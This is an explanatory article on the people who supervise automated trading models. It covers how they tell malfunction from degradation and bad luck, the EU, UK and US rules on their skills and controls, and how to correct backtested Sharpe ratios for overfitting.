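# The human supervisor of an automated trading model: role, skills and when to intervene

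## What does a person supervising an automated trading model do?

Algorithmic trading uses computer programs to carry out some or all of the steps between market data and a completed trade. In its fullest form, a program called an automated trading model chooses what to buy and sell, calculates how much, and sends the orders to an exchange without human approval. *Algorithmic Trading Review*, a survey by researchers at University College London, cites a 2011 figure of over 73% of US share volume for algorithmic trading of all kinds.

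Firms still make a person answerable for each live model. This person, the model supervisor, may scale the model down, pause it or overrule it, but leaves it alone most of the time. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper about human involvement in AI systems generally rather than in trading, describes an overseer as someone who can step in without taking part in every decision. Someone who must approve each decision is part of the decision process, but if approval turns into rubber-stamping, an attentive person outside that process may well provide better oversight. In trading, a person often cannot approve each order, because the fastest algorithms react to the market in millionths or billionths of a second, as Min and Borch (2022) point out in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*.

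### One decision, from data to profit or loss

The University College London researchers describe a simple momentum model, which buys shares that have been rising and sells shares that have been falling. A trade passes through five stages, and a person can act at each.

The supervisor first checks the prices the model reads, because some are wrong. The researchers dropped eight of the 414 large US companies from their test data because the companies' daily returns were so abnormal. A supervisor who sees a suspicious or frozen price feed can keep the model from trading on it.

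The program next makes a forecast, using a part that practitioners call the alpha model. Here, the alpha model is a single comparison. If a share trades above its average price over the last 60 minutes, the program predicts that it will keep rising. Many firms have moved well beyond such rules. According to the University of Copenhagen's notice of *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), a book by the sociologist Christian Borch based on more than 200 interviews, firms now build models that generate the trading strategies themselves and can be opaque even to their designers. The supervisor of such a model can't check a forecast against a written rule, so more of the human work has to happen before launch. *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery* (2026), which deals with automated searches for trading signals, assigns people the task of deciding which risks are unacceptable and how much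 evidence a signal needs before it is used to trade real money.

The program then uses estimates of risk and trading cost to turn forecasts into positions, the amounts to hold. With $1 million split equally among ten stocks, a buy signal for Google at $591.93 becomes an order for 168 shares, worth roughly $100,000. At this stage, the supervisor can make every position smaller by cutting the model's capital or its limits.

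An execution program places the order, choosing the exchange, the timing and the type of order. A market order trades at the current price, while a limit order sets the worst acceptable price. This is the last point at which a person can stop the trade. Once the order has gone through, the only way to undo it is to make the opposite trade and pay the costs.

The supervisor checks profit or loss last, along with how much worse the firm's price was than the price when the program made its decision. If the portfolio's value drops below a preset threshold, the example model automatically sells everything and shuts off. In that case, the supervisor decides only when to restart it.

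### How often a healthy model loses money

Suppose a firm gives a model $100 million of capital. The model's volatility, the standard deviation of its returns, is 10% a year, or $10 million, and its Sharpe ratio is 1. The Sharpe ratio is the average yearly return above the risk-free rate (the return on safe short-term government debt) divided by volatility, so on average the model makes $10 million a year more than the capital would earn at that rate.

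The figure of 1 is an assumption, and a real supervisor never knows the true value. A supervisor usually starts with a backtest, a simulation of how the model would have traded on past data. *Algorithmic Trading Review* tries every combination of settings on five years of prices, keeps the one with the best Sharpe ratio, and tests it on a sixth year. Picking the best of many settings tends to overstate performance, so the test uses a year that played no part in the choice.

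How often does this healthy model lose money? Over a fraction *t* of a year its average profit grows in proportion to *t*, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of *t*. If returns follow a normal distribution and each day is independent of the last, the chance of a loss is Φ(−S√t), where S is the Sharpe ratio and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 252 trading days in a year, and profit counted above the risk-free rate:

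| Period | Average profit | Standard deviation | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | $0.04 million | $0.63 million | 47% |
| Month | $0.83 million | $2.89 million | 39% |
| Year | $10 million | $10 million | 16% |

Even when it is working properly, the model has about 120 losing days and four or five losing months in an average year. On roughly one day in twenty, it loses more than $1 million.

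A model that has stopped working altogether, with a Sharpe ratio of zero, loses on 50% of trading days, or 126 a year, compared with 120 for the working model. Nobody watching a screen will notice six extra losing days spread over a year.

Real returns include more extreme days than a normal distribution would. This matters more for judging the size of a loss, particularly a drawdown, than for counting losing days. A drawdown is the fall in cumulative profit from its previous peak. If the model's cumulative profit peaked at $14 million in June and is $9 million in August, the drawdown is $5 million. The supervisor needs a separate calculation to judge whether that is alarming.

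### Malfunction, degradation and noise

A loss alone is weak evidence of anything. The supervisor has to work out which of three explanations fits, because each requires a different response.

A malfunction occurs when faulty code, data, settings or orders make the system do something nobody designed it to do. The standard example is Knight Capital, a large US trading firm. On August 1, 2012, dormant code became active and generated millions of erroneous orders. Min and Borch put the loss at more than $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute, which is what the $100 million model earns in an average year. The only sensible response to a malfunction is to stop the model at once. The evidence usually lies in the orders, positions and data, such as an order of the wrong size or holdings that don't match the model's targets. Profit is a poor guide because a faulty model can easily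 make money for an afternoon, and the supervisor should stop it even then.

Degradation is harder to notice because the model still runs exactly as designed, but its expected return has permanently fallen. Min and Borch describe a simple strategy that watches for buy orders piling up at an exchange, buys ahead of the expected price rise and sells afterwards. They note that it may no longer be widely profitable because it is so simple. A model still running that strategy would pass every technical check. The supervisor could see the problem only in the model's returns, and would need months or years of them to tell a lasting decline from bad luck.

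Noise is bad luck, the chance variation in a healthy model's results. The right response is to do nothing, which is hard in the fifth losing month of a year.

The supervisor works on two time scales because some false alarms, signals to intervene when the model is healthy, cost far more than others. Halting the $100 million model for a day over a strange order that turns out to be fine costs the firm about $40,000 of expected profit plus some trading costs, which is small compared with the loss from a malfunction like Knight Capital's. Switching a healthy model off for six months after a poor quarter costs about $5 million, over a hundred times as much. The supervisor should therefore act on a suspected malfunction within seconds to hours, even on thin evidence, but take time to assess suspected degradation statistically.

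It makes sense to check for a malfunction first, because the supervisor can often rule one out the same day by comparing what the model should have sent with what the exchange received. The remaining explanations are degradation and noise, which can't be told apart from log files. Degradation is also hard to identify in practice because it is defined as permanent, and a supervisor can only be sure of that in hindsight.

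### The actions open to the supervisor

| Action | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Nothing | The model trades as before |
| Reduce | Every position shrinks, for example by half | The Sharpe ratio, roughly; average profit and volatility both halve |
| Pause | The model sends no new orders | Existing positions, which keep gaining or losing |
| Cancel orders | All unexecuted orders disappear from the market | Trades that have already gone through |
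| Overrule a trade | The supervisor blocks or alters one position | The rest of the portfolio, which may now be lopsided |
| Send back for retraining | Researchers refit the model on newer data | The old version, running or paused in the meantime |

The kill function lets a firm immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders in an emergency. The firm still bears the risk of trades already executed. If it has bought $50 million of shares by mistake, it still owns them, and somebody must decide whether to sell into a market that may already be falling. Britain's bank regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, or PRA (2018), uses the related term "kill switch" for controls that stop trading until a person restarts it. It expects firms to decide in advance what happens to outstanding orders and who has the authority to restart trading.

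An override is a discretionary human change to what the model would have done, such as cancelling a trade, cutting a position or switching the model off. The momentum model's built-in brake is not an override, because its designers fixed the threshold before anyone knew what the market would do.

When the model malfunctions, the supervisor cancels its orders and pauses it. When its performance degrades, the supervisor scales it back, then has it retrained or retired. The supervisor can also overrule a single trade. This corrects a small malfunction if the supervisor knows that the price behind the trade is wrong. But overruling a trade merely out of dislike replaces the model's forecast with a personal one, and it can do damage beyond that trade. Many models hold some shares and bet against others so that general market moves cancel out, and removing one side exposes the firm to those moves.

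### Who else watches the model

The supervisor is usually the trader in charge of the algorithm or, in a fund, a portfolio manager. Other people watch the same model for different reasons. *General Organisational Requirements*, the first chapter of the 2016 European regulation RTS 6, sets out much of how their duties are divided. The UK has kept the regulation in its own law.

RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk controller to monitor trading in real time. The controller must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge them. The PRA also expects risk staff to have the authority to restrict algorithmic trading. Compliance staff check that the trading is lawful, for example that it doesn't manipulate the market. They need only a general understanding of the algorithms, but they must either hold the kill function themselves or be in contact at all times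 with whoever does.

The model validator tests the model before launch and again at intervals. The PRA expects the testing team to be competent and to have had no part in writing the code. Under RTS 6, the risk management function writes a validation report every year.

The real-time monitoring in RTS 6 is meant to detect signs of disorderly trading, so it can miss a model that is slowly losing its edge but still trading in an orderly way. The PRA makes each algorithm's owner accountable for its performance as well as its use. In practice, that leaves the supervisor mostly responsible for dealing with the decline, and the supervisor may also have the most to lose from admitting it.

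Real firms divide these roles less clearly. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in British markets, covered ten firms that trade with their own money. Many kept detailed lists of who owned each algorithm and who could operate it, but some lists left out the operators. Some compliance teams challenged the traders hard, while others lacked the technical knowledge to do so. Banks have had similar trouble dividing the work. "There's no script for algo trading risk management," Jason Conn, a risk head at Citi, told a conference, according to Risk.net's *Keeping the robots honest*. He added that some of Citi's peers had brought in their model risk teams.

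### High-frequency desks, systematic funds and execution desks

A high-frequency desk holds positions very briefly, sometimes for less than a second, so its supervisor mostly guards against malfunctions. Min and Borch did fieldwork at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people whose machine-learning system trades futures in Chicago. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both of the undersea cables that the firm used for monitoring. The trading system sat next to the exchange and carried on unaffected. The head of trading tried a manual monitoring tool from the exchange, judged it insufficient, and used the kill switch. The whole process took almost 30 minutes. As far as anyone knew the model was healthy, but nobody could any longer have told a malfunction from noise, and that was reason enough. (Min and Borch think Tyler Capital more cautious than most firms. They also observe that 30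 minutes is slow, given that Knight Capital collapsed in 45.)

Supervisors of high-frequency models may find degradation easier to detect. For such a model with a Sharpe ratio of 5, the same formula gives losses on 38% of days but in only 7% of months, so a losing month would be a meaningful sign of degradation.

A systematic fund, which follows fixed rules or a trained model and may hold positions for days or months, is closer to the $100 million example. The supervisor still checks data and orders every day, but the hard part is judging whether the strategy can still earn returns. The risk chief of Man AHL, a fund manager of this type, compares watching machine-learning models to monitoring human portfolio managers in Risk.net's *Robo traders not so different from us, says Man AHL risk chief*. The comparison seems fair when it comes to patience, since one bad month is not enough reason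 to fire a portfolio manager or stop a model. It fits less well when the supervisor wants to know why a position exists, because they can't ask a model as they would a portfolio manager.

On a desk that uses execution algorithms, a person has already decided what to trade, and the program controls only how the order is carried out. A common method, volume-weighted average price or VWAP, spreads a large order over the day in line with the usual pattern of trading. The Sharpe ratio means little here, so the supervisor instead compares the prices obtained with a benchmark and watches whether the market can absorb the order. On May 6, 2010, a US mutual fund used an algorithm to sell 75,000 stock-index futures worth $4.1 billion. In the official account, which Min and Borch summarise, the program kept going until it had sold every contract, and the sale set off a wave of selling by other algorithms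 in what became known as the Flash Crash. The fund had already decided to sell, so a supervisor on that desk had only to choose whether to slow the order down or cancel the rest while prices were collapsing.

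## What skills do regulators require of the supervisor?

European law requires the staff responsible for a firm's trading models to have enough knowledge for the job, but mostly lets the firm decide how much is enough. The main rule is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018. It gives the supervisor's duties to the "trader in charge" of each algorithm and to the firm's risk and compliance staff, and does not define a separate supervisor role.

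RTS 6 covers investment firms, such as brokers and companies that trade with their own money. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II*, a study based on interviews with 19 people in 2021, treats a quantitative hedge fund as subject to RTS 6 only indirectly, through the firms it trades with. If the $100 million model belonged to such a fund, these rules might affect its supervisor mainly through limits that a broker puts on the fund's orders.

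A firm can't avoid RTS 6 by having someone approve each order. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, trading is algorithmic if a program sets the timing, price, size or any other detail of an order except where to send it. Trading isn't algorithmic if the program only suggests an investment and a trader places the order by hand.

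### Knowledge and training

Article 3 of RTS 6 requires staff to have "sufficient technical knowledge" of four things: the firm's trading systems and algorithms, how to monitor and test them, the strategies the algorithms carry out, and the firm's legal obligations. For the momentum model, the supervisor would need to know that the strategy will probably lose money when prices suddenly reverse. A supervisor who doesn't know this may mistake an ordinary bad day for a fault.

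The firm must specify the skills it needs. New staff can have those skills already or learn them after joining, but the firm must keep training them and evaluate them regularly. Staff involved in submitting orders must also be trained in the order systems and in market abuse. Article 3 doesn't require an exam or a minimum number of training hours. It also doesn't define "sufficient", so two firms running the same model could set quite different standards and both believe they comply.

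Risk and compliance staff need enough knowledge to follow up automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge traders when trading looks disorderly or abusive. Authority belongs among the skill requirements, even though it isn't a skill, because a risk controller who spots a problem can do little about it if the trader won't listen.

Article 2 sets a lower standard for compliance staff, who need a general understanding of how the algorithms work and must stay in continuous contact with people who know the technical detail. They aren't required to read the code. Someone who could explain that the momentum model compares each price with its average over the last 60 minutes would presumably meet the standard for general understanding.

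### Watching the model in real time

Article 16 requires the risk controller who monitors trading alongside the trader in charge to be independent. According to ESMA, for example, the head of a trading desk doesn't qualify because they are too close to the desk's traders, and an IT department doesn't qualify because it lacks the power to challenge traders. A supervisor who is also the trader in charge therefore can't rely on their own boss as the risk controller.

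The monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of the event, but this limit doesn't apply to the response. The people who receive the alert must act "in a timely manner", and the firm must have a process for remedial action "as soon as possible". At the rate Knight Capital lost money, a five-second delay would cost about $850,000 and a ten-minute delay about $100 million.

Article 15 also requires a counter that disables a strategy once it has executed a preset number of times, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. RTS 6 doesn't specify what that person must check first, so a busy trader could simply restart the strategy and wait for the counter to trip again. ESMA expects firms to write down what staff should do in this situation.

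### Releasing an order that a control has blocked

Before an order leaves the firm, automatic controls check its price, value and volume, as well as the number of messages the firm is sending. Suppose the momentum model usually sends orders worth $100,000 and the firm blocks anything above $250,000. One morning the model produces an order for $1 million. The model may be malfunctioning, or the firm may have multiplied the model's capital by ten the night before and forgotten to raise the limit.

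Article 15(6) lets the firm send the order anyway, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the request, and a designated individual must authorise it. The supervisor can't release the order on their own judgement, however sure they are that it is sound.

ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which traders can't bypass, from soft blocks, which warn a trader that an order is getting close to a limit. In ESMA's view, traders shouldn't override a hard block, even with somebody else's consent, until the firm has thoroughly reviewed the limit behind it. They also shouldn't split a $1 million order into five of $200,000 to get under the limit. A trader may override a soft block, though ESMA recommends requiring a deliberate step, such as retyping the order. If a firm lets its traders set their own soft blocks, ESMA wants them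 trained to choose the thresholds. This is one of the few places where a regulator names a specific quantitative skill.

RTS 6 requires a second person to verify the request before a blocked order goes out, but it has no comparable check before a supervisor cancels a sound order or switches off a model that is working properly. For these interventions, it only requires the firm to have a policy on using the kill function and a way to shut a model down without disrupting the market. This makes sense if the aim is to protect the market, because an order that nobody sends can't cause a crash, but it doesn't restrain a supervisor who intervenes too often.

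### Amendments up to late 2026

The parts of RTS 6 that deal with people appear to be unchanged as of late 2026. ESMA's briefing of February 2026 still relies on the original requirements for compliance staff, trading controls and real-time monitoring. The National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions* describes a British proposal, open for comment until 6 November 2026, that would remove short-selling flags from the records RTS 6 requires but would not affect staffing. The British government's online copy of RTS 6 leaves out amendments made by the country's financial regulators, so British firms also have to check the regulators' websites.

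### How British firms apply the rules

The FCA began its 2025 review of ten trading firms by reading each firm's latest self-assessment against RTS 6, its validation report and the supporting documents. It checked whether the firm had dealt with every part of the regulation and whether the evidence supported the firm's conclusions. It then requested data and met firms to look at particular areas more closely. This method is better at finding missing documents than missing skills. The FCA also rarely said how many firms a finding applied to, so readers often can't tell whether "some firms" means two or five.

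The FCA found that some self-assessments skipped parts of RTS 6 altogether, such as compliance training. Some compliance staff poorly understood the controls that check orders before and after trading. In some firms the risk function did more of the oversight instead, which may be reasonable if the risk staff know more. At the better firms, compliance staff questioned developers before launch about how an algorithm would behave in the market.

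Many of the firms' algorithm inventories also described what each algorithm was supposed to do, and some included its risk limits. That description is very important to a supervisor, because a malfunction is hard to recognise without knowing what the designers intended. Someone who takes over a model from a departed colleague may have little other information about it.

The firms were weaker on algorithms from outside suppliers. Most of the ten built their own, but those that bought them relied on the supplier to test them in simulated markets, and some had a poor technical understanding of how the supplier had developed them. Under RTS 6, a firm remains fully responsible when it buys an algorithm and must know enough about what it has bought. ESMA adds that a firm must be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent.

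The follow-up seems to have been light. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, reports that the regulator used attestations with two firms. An attestation is a formal statement from a firm about what it has done or will do. By September 2025 the regulator had sent no further data requests.

Practitioners in the 2021 interviews were blunter than the FCA. One senior compliance officer said knowledge was "siloed" and thought very few people outside the trading desk and the developers could explain, even in basic terms, what each algorithm did. Another said most compliance staff can only go by what the programmer tells them, so they don't provide an independent check. This person preferred to recruit monitors who had worked as traders or programmers. A third had spent much of a career in algorithmic compliance and couldn't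 read code.

The interviewees came from the researcher's own network and most worked for brokers, so their remarks don't show how common the problem is. But the FCA found similar unevenness four years later among a different type of firm, which makes the interviews harder to dismiss as mere complaints. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* also reports that practitioners generally understood RTS 6 itself well, but that some lacked knowledge of algorithms, code and trading strategies.

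### Exams and certificates in the United States and Britain

One interviewee wanted regulators to introduce exams for people who monitor algorithms. The United States has gone some way towards this. Since January 2017, FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, has required people to register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy in shares, or if they direct or supervise that work from day to day. To register, they must pass an exam, the Series 57.

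A supervisor at a brokerage may therefore have to pass the exam, but it deals mainly with trading rules, reporting and record-keeping rather than with how to tell a failing strategy from an unlucky one. The requirement also focuses on people who create or change a strategy, so it applies less clearly to someone who only monitors one. And because FINRA's rules bind its member brokers, a hedge fund that isn't a member can let someone who has never taken the exam supervise a model.

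Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to brokers with direct access to a market. These brokers must have controls that stop erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. The rule sets no knowledge requirements for the supervisor. It resembles the order controls in Article 15 of RTS 6 much more than the staffing rules in Article 3.

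The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators on 17 April, replaced SR 11-7, the long-standing guidance on model risk for American banks. The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", meaning that objective experts examine a model critically and can get it changed. They need technical expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation for others to listen to them. The guidance sets out what these experts need much more clearly than RTS 6 does, but a bank that ignores it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

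Britain leaves it to employers to judge whether supervisors are competent. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a firm must certify every year that people in certain roles are fit and proper to do their jobs. They include those who approve the launch of a trading algorithm and those who monitor whether its use still complies with the rules. The FCA sets exams for some people who deal with retail clients, such as investment advisers, but it had none for wholesale trading staff when the interview study was published. The regime may change, since Akin's *EU/UK Regulatory Round-Up* (2026) lists a review of it among the developments of autumn 2026.

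Banks and the largest British investment firms must also meet the PRA's 2018 expectations, which again let the firm judge whether its testing team is competent. An outsider can verify that someone has passed an American exam. A British certificate can in principle cover the skills that matter for a particular model, but its value depends on whether anyone at the firm knows enough to assess them.

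### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closer than RTS 6 to describing what a model supervisor must be able to do. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations.

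But Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and ESMA states that AI-based algorithmic trading isn't currently one of them. The financial uses on the Act's high-risk list are narrower, such as assessing whether a person is creditworthy. Algorithmic trading could be added later, because the list is reviewed every year. A trading system that interacts directly with the public may already have to meet the Act's transparency rules, which are separate from its rules on human oversight.

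Even if Article 14 did apply, it would address only the risk of trusting the machine too much. It doesn't cover the risk of trusting it too little, as when a supervisor switches off a sound model after a bad quarter.

For now, the more demanding expectations about AI come from ESMA's reading of RTS 6. ESMA infers from the rule on compliance staff that trading algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. Firms may find this hard to do with models that are opaque even to their designers. One practitioner in the 2021 interviews said that some machine-learning decisions were so complex that they didn't leave a very clear audit trail. ESMA doesn't specify how complete an explanation has to be.

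ESMA also says that firms should consider retesting a model after retraining it. This is harder to apply to a model that adjusts itself every night, because each change is small but after a year the model may trade quite differently from the version the firm tested. ESMA expects firms to manage this risk, so somebody has to compare today's model with the approved version as well as with yesterday's.

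### What the rules leave out: lost profitability

None of the 29 articles of RTS 6 mentions profit, so a model that loses money in an orderly way can pass real-time monitoring and the regulation's other checks. The annual validation must evaluate the firm's strategies, and a good validator might well ask whether they still make money, but RTS 6 does not require the validator to ask.

The law covers malfunction in much more detail than degradation. This is sensible, because RTS 6 exists largely to protect markets from badly run algorithms, and a firm that slowly loses its own money in an orderly way does little harm to anyone else. But it means a supervisor could meet every legal requirement for knowledge and training without having learned how to judge whether a strategy has stopped working.

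The US Federal Reserve's guidance for banks describes how validation can reveal that a model's performance is deteriorating. It advises banks to compare a model's output with actual outcomes and to consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model if the results keep falling outside the bank's own thresholds. It doesn't suggest what those thresholds should be or how long a bank should wait before acting.

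Setting a threshold takes more statistical skill than it may seem. A bank might reasonably set a rule to suspend any model that loses money three months in a row. On the same assumptions as before, the healthy $100 million model has roughly a one-in-three chance of triggering that rule at least once in any given year.

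## What must the supervisor know about the model?

Any rule for suspending a model depends on what the model should earn when it is working properly. The supervisor usually takes that figure from a backtest, which nearly always overstates it. To estimate the size of the overstatement, the supervisor must know how the researchers built and selected the model.

### What to write down before launch

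The supervisor should be able to explain in a few sentences why the model ought to make money. For the momentum model, the reason might be that investors react slowly to news, so a share that has started to rise still has further to go. This may be wrong, but somebody can check it by testing whether the model earns more on shares that have recently been in the news. Saying that the model did well in the backtest isn't enough, because no prediction like this follows from it.

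The supervisor also needs to know which data the model uses and when each item became available. Companies publish annual accounts months after the year ends, so a backtest that uses December's figures in January relies on information that was not yet public. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (Falck, Rej and Thesmar, 2021) avoids this by assuming that accounts become available four months after the financial year ends.

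A model's training objective affects how it trades. Many automated searches for trading signals score each signal by its information coefficient, the correlation between its forecasts and the returns that follow. *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery* treats profit after costs as a separate measure, because costs grow with turnover, the share of the portfolio that the model replaces. A signal with a high information coefficient can still lose money if its forecasts flip every day.

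Suppose the $100 million model holds $100 million of shares and replaces a tenth of them daily. It keeps a position for about ten trading days and trades $20 million a day, counting both purchases and sales. If trading costs 0.05% of the amount traded, the firm pays about $2.5 million a year. A wrong setting that doubled the turnover would cost the firm another $2.5 million, a quarter of the expected profit, and someone looking only at returns could easily blame the forecasts. *SHARP* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a trading system that uses a language model, simulated 1,000 portfolios that picked shares at random every day. With a cost of 0.05% per trade, the portfolios lost about 8% on average in 122 trading days.

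Exposures are the ways profit depends on something other than the forecasts, such as the whole market rising. If the model usually loses 0.2% when the market falls by 1%, a $600,000 loss on a day when the market falls by 3% is no surprise. The supervisor should also write down in advance when the model is likely to lose, because any loss is easy to explain afterwards. If the note for the momentum model reads "loses when prices suddenly reverse", a large loss during a steady trend needs a different explanation.

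Finally, the supervisor must know which version of the code is live and with which settings, since the backtest describes only the version the researchers tested. The supervisor should also record which software ran the backtest. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) reports that the same strategy can have materially different Sharpe ratios in different programs, even without overfitting.

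### Why the best backtest looks too good

Overfitting means tailoring a model to accidents in past data that won't recur. It doesn't take bad faith, only a researcher who tries many versions and keeps the best. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, worked out how good the best version looks when all of them are worthless. With *y* years of data, the measured Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√y. The best of *N* independent versions then has an expected Sharpe ratio of roughly

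(1/√y) × [(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. The formula gives these values:

| Worthless versions tried | Best Sharpe ratio, 1 year of data | Best Sharpe ratio, 5 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 2.77 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 |

So a researcher who tries 45 worthless versions on five years of prices can expect to find one that looks as good as the $100 million model.

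The formula overstates the problem when the versions are similar. A momentum model with a 60-minute average makes nearly the same trades as one with a 61-minute average, so a thousand neighbouring settings may amount to only a few dozen independent ones. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating this smaller number statistically.

Testing the winning strategy on held-back data helps only if the researchers don't keep returning to the same data until something passes. López de Prado (2017), in *The 10 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail*, estimates that it typically takes about 20 attempts to find a false strategy at the usual 5% significance level. *VST* (2026), which studies AI agents that search for trading signals, reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for the 20 best of 852 candidate portfolios. It describes this figure as inflated because testing on held-back data doesn't remove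 the effect of having selected the best portfolios.

### How to correct the Sharpe ratio

Many practitioners simply cut a backtested Sharpe ratio in half. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, call this a serious mistake, because the right cut depends on how strong the result was and how many strategies the researchers tried. Their simplest method has three steps:

1. Multiply the Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of years, and find the probability *p* that a single worthless strategy would do at least as well (in either direction).
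2. Calculate the probability that at least one of *N* worthless strategies would do so, which is 1 − (1 − p)^N.
3. Find the Sharpe ratio that would have had this larger probability if the researchers had tested only one strategy.

In their example, a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years falls to 0.32 if it was the best of 200.

Suppose the $100 million model had a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 in a five-year backtest and was the best of 45 versions. The probability that a single worthless strategy would do this well is about 0.0008, but the probability that the best of 45 worthless strategies would is 0.035. The corrected Sharpe ratio is about 0.94, so the firm should expect about $9.4 million a year instead of $15 million. With the same data and number of trials, a backtested ratio of 1 falls to about 0.2, while a ratio of 3 falls only to about 2.7. Halving these ratios would give 0.5 and 1.5, which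 is much too high for the weak strategy and too low for the strong one.

The answer also depends on which errors the firm wants to avoid. Harvey and Liu give an example with six strategies, five of which pass an ordinary 5% test. Only one passes the Bonferroni correction and two pass Holm's. Both corrections are meant to prevent even a single false discovery. Four strategies pass a third method, which limits the proportion of false discoveries. The third method is probably adequate for a fund that runs many small models, but probably not for a fund that puts all its money into one model.

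The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in 2014, compares a backtest with the best result that luck would produce. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) gives the formula as

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4)]

Here SR is the Sharpe ratio per period, T is the number of returns, and SR₀ is the highest Sharpe ratio expected among N worthless strategies. The skewness γ₃ measures whether returns lean towards large gains or large losses, and the kurtosis γ₄ measures how common extreme returns are. A promising strategy scores lower if it makes steady small gains and occasionally takes a huge loss.

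For the same backtest of 1.5, with normally distributed returns, the calculation is roughly (1.5 − 1.0) × √5 = 1.12, which gives a score of 87%. Ignoring the other 44 versions would have given more than 99.9%. At 87%, the model misses the conventional 95% standard, although the 0.035 from Harvey and Liu's method would pass a 5% test. When a backtest passes one test and fails the other, it seems sensible to treat the model as unproven and start it with less capital.

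After many trials on a short record, almost no strategy can pass. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* counted 545 trials against 139 days of test data, so a strategy needed a daily Sharpe ratio above 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, and none came close.

All of this relies on an honest count of the trials, which Bailey and colleagues note that analysts rarely report. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), which tests strategies that language models discover, takes the count from an automatic log of every distinct strategy evaluation. Without such a log, any corrected Sharpe ratio is partly a guess. A supervisor can ask for the log without knowing how to write the model's code.

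### What predicts the fall in performance

Even a real edge can shrink. *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery* lists four causes: shifts in market conditions, crowding (many firms holding similar positions), changes in liquidity and higher trading costs. Falck and colleagues tried to measure how much of the decline comes from competition and how much from overfitting.

One study rebuilt 72 stock-picking signals from academic journals and kept the 60 that had a Sharpe ratio of at least 0.3 in the period the original researchers studied. Their Sharpe ratios fell by an average of 43% after publication. An earlier study by McLean and Pontiff, which used a slightly larger set, found a fall of 58%.

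The best predictor was the year of publication, which explained 30% of the variation in how far signals' performance fell after publication. The expected fall grew by five percentage points with each later year. Measures of overfitting explained another 15% of the variation. Signals that took more than two operations to calculate did worse after publication, as did signals whose performance depended heavily on a few observations. To test for this dependence, Falck and colleagues removed the most profitable 0.1% of stock positions each month, and separately dropped a random tenth of the stocks 100 times to see how much the Sharpe ratio changed. Measures of how easily other investors could trade the signal explained only about two percentage points more of the variation.

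Competition may still matter. Later researchers may have searched harder for patterns, but hedge funds also had more money to exploit the patterns they published, so the year of publication could reflect either cause. The study also found that the statistical strength of the original result only weakly predicted decline. This weakens the case for the corrections above, which rely on that strength, and makes the tests with missing data more valuable.

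The numbers don't apply directly to a private model, because competitors can't read about it in a journal and the sample contains no signals published after 2010. The fitted trend also can't continue, since it already implies that a signal published in 2010 would keep almost none of its Sharpe ratio. A supervisor shouldn't apply the 43% cut on top of a correction for multiple trials, because the 43% already includes overfitting.

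If the $100 million model earns a Sharpe ratio of 0.94 after showing 1.5 in the backtest, it hasn't degraded, since the backtest probably overstated its return. The supervisor should compare live results with the corrected backtest figure. Otherwise, a healthy model will seem to be failing from its first day.

### Machine-learning and language-model traders

The simple momentum model bought Google because the price was above its 60-minute average, and anyone can explain that. A model that combines 200 inputs has no comparably short explanation for a single trade. López de Prado recommends studying feature importance, which means measuring how much each input contributes to the predictions and whether it matters all the time or only in some conditions. This can show that a supposed momentum model really depends on trading volume, but it won't fully explain an individual trade.

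If the trading system uses an outside company's language model, the supervisor has to know exactly which version. Chen and colleagues tested their system with two small OpenAI models. With technology shares, the worst drawdown was 7.3% with GPT-4o-mini and 27.3% with GPT-4.1-mini. With shares in consumer businesses, the system made 16.8% with GPT-4o-mini and lost 0.5% with GPT-4.1-mini. It developed separate trading rules for each model, so the language model alone may not explain the differences. Still, changing the version seems closer to launching a new strategy than to updating software.

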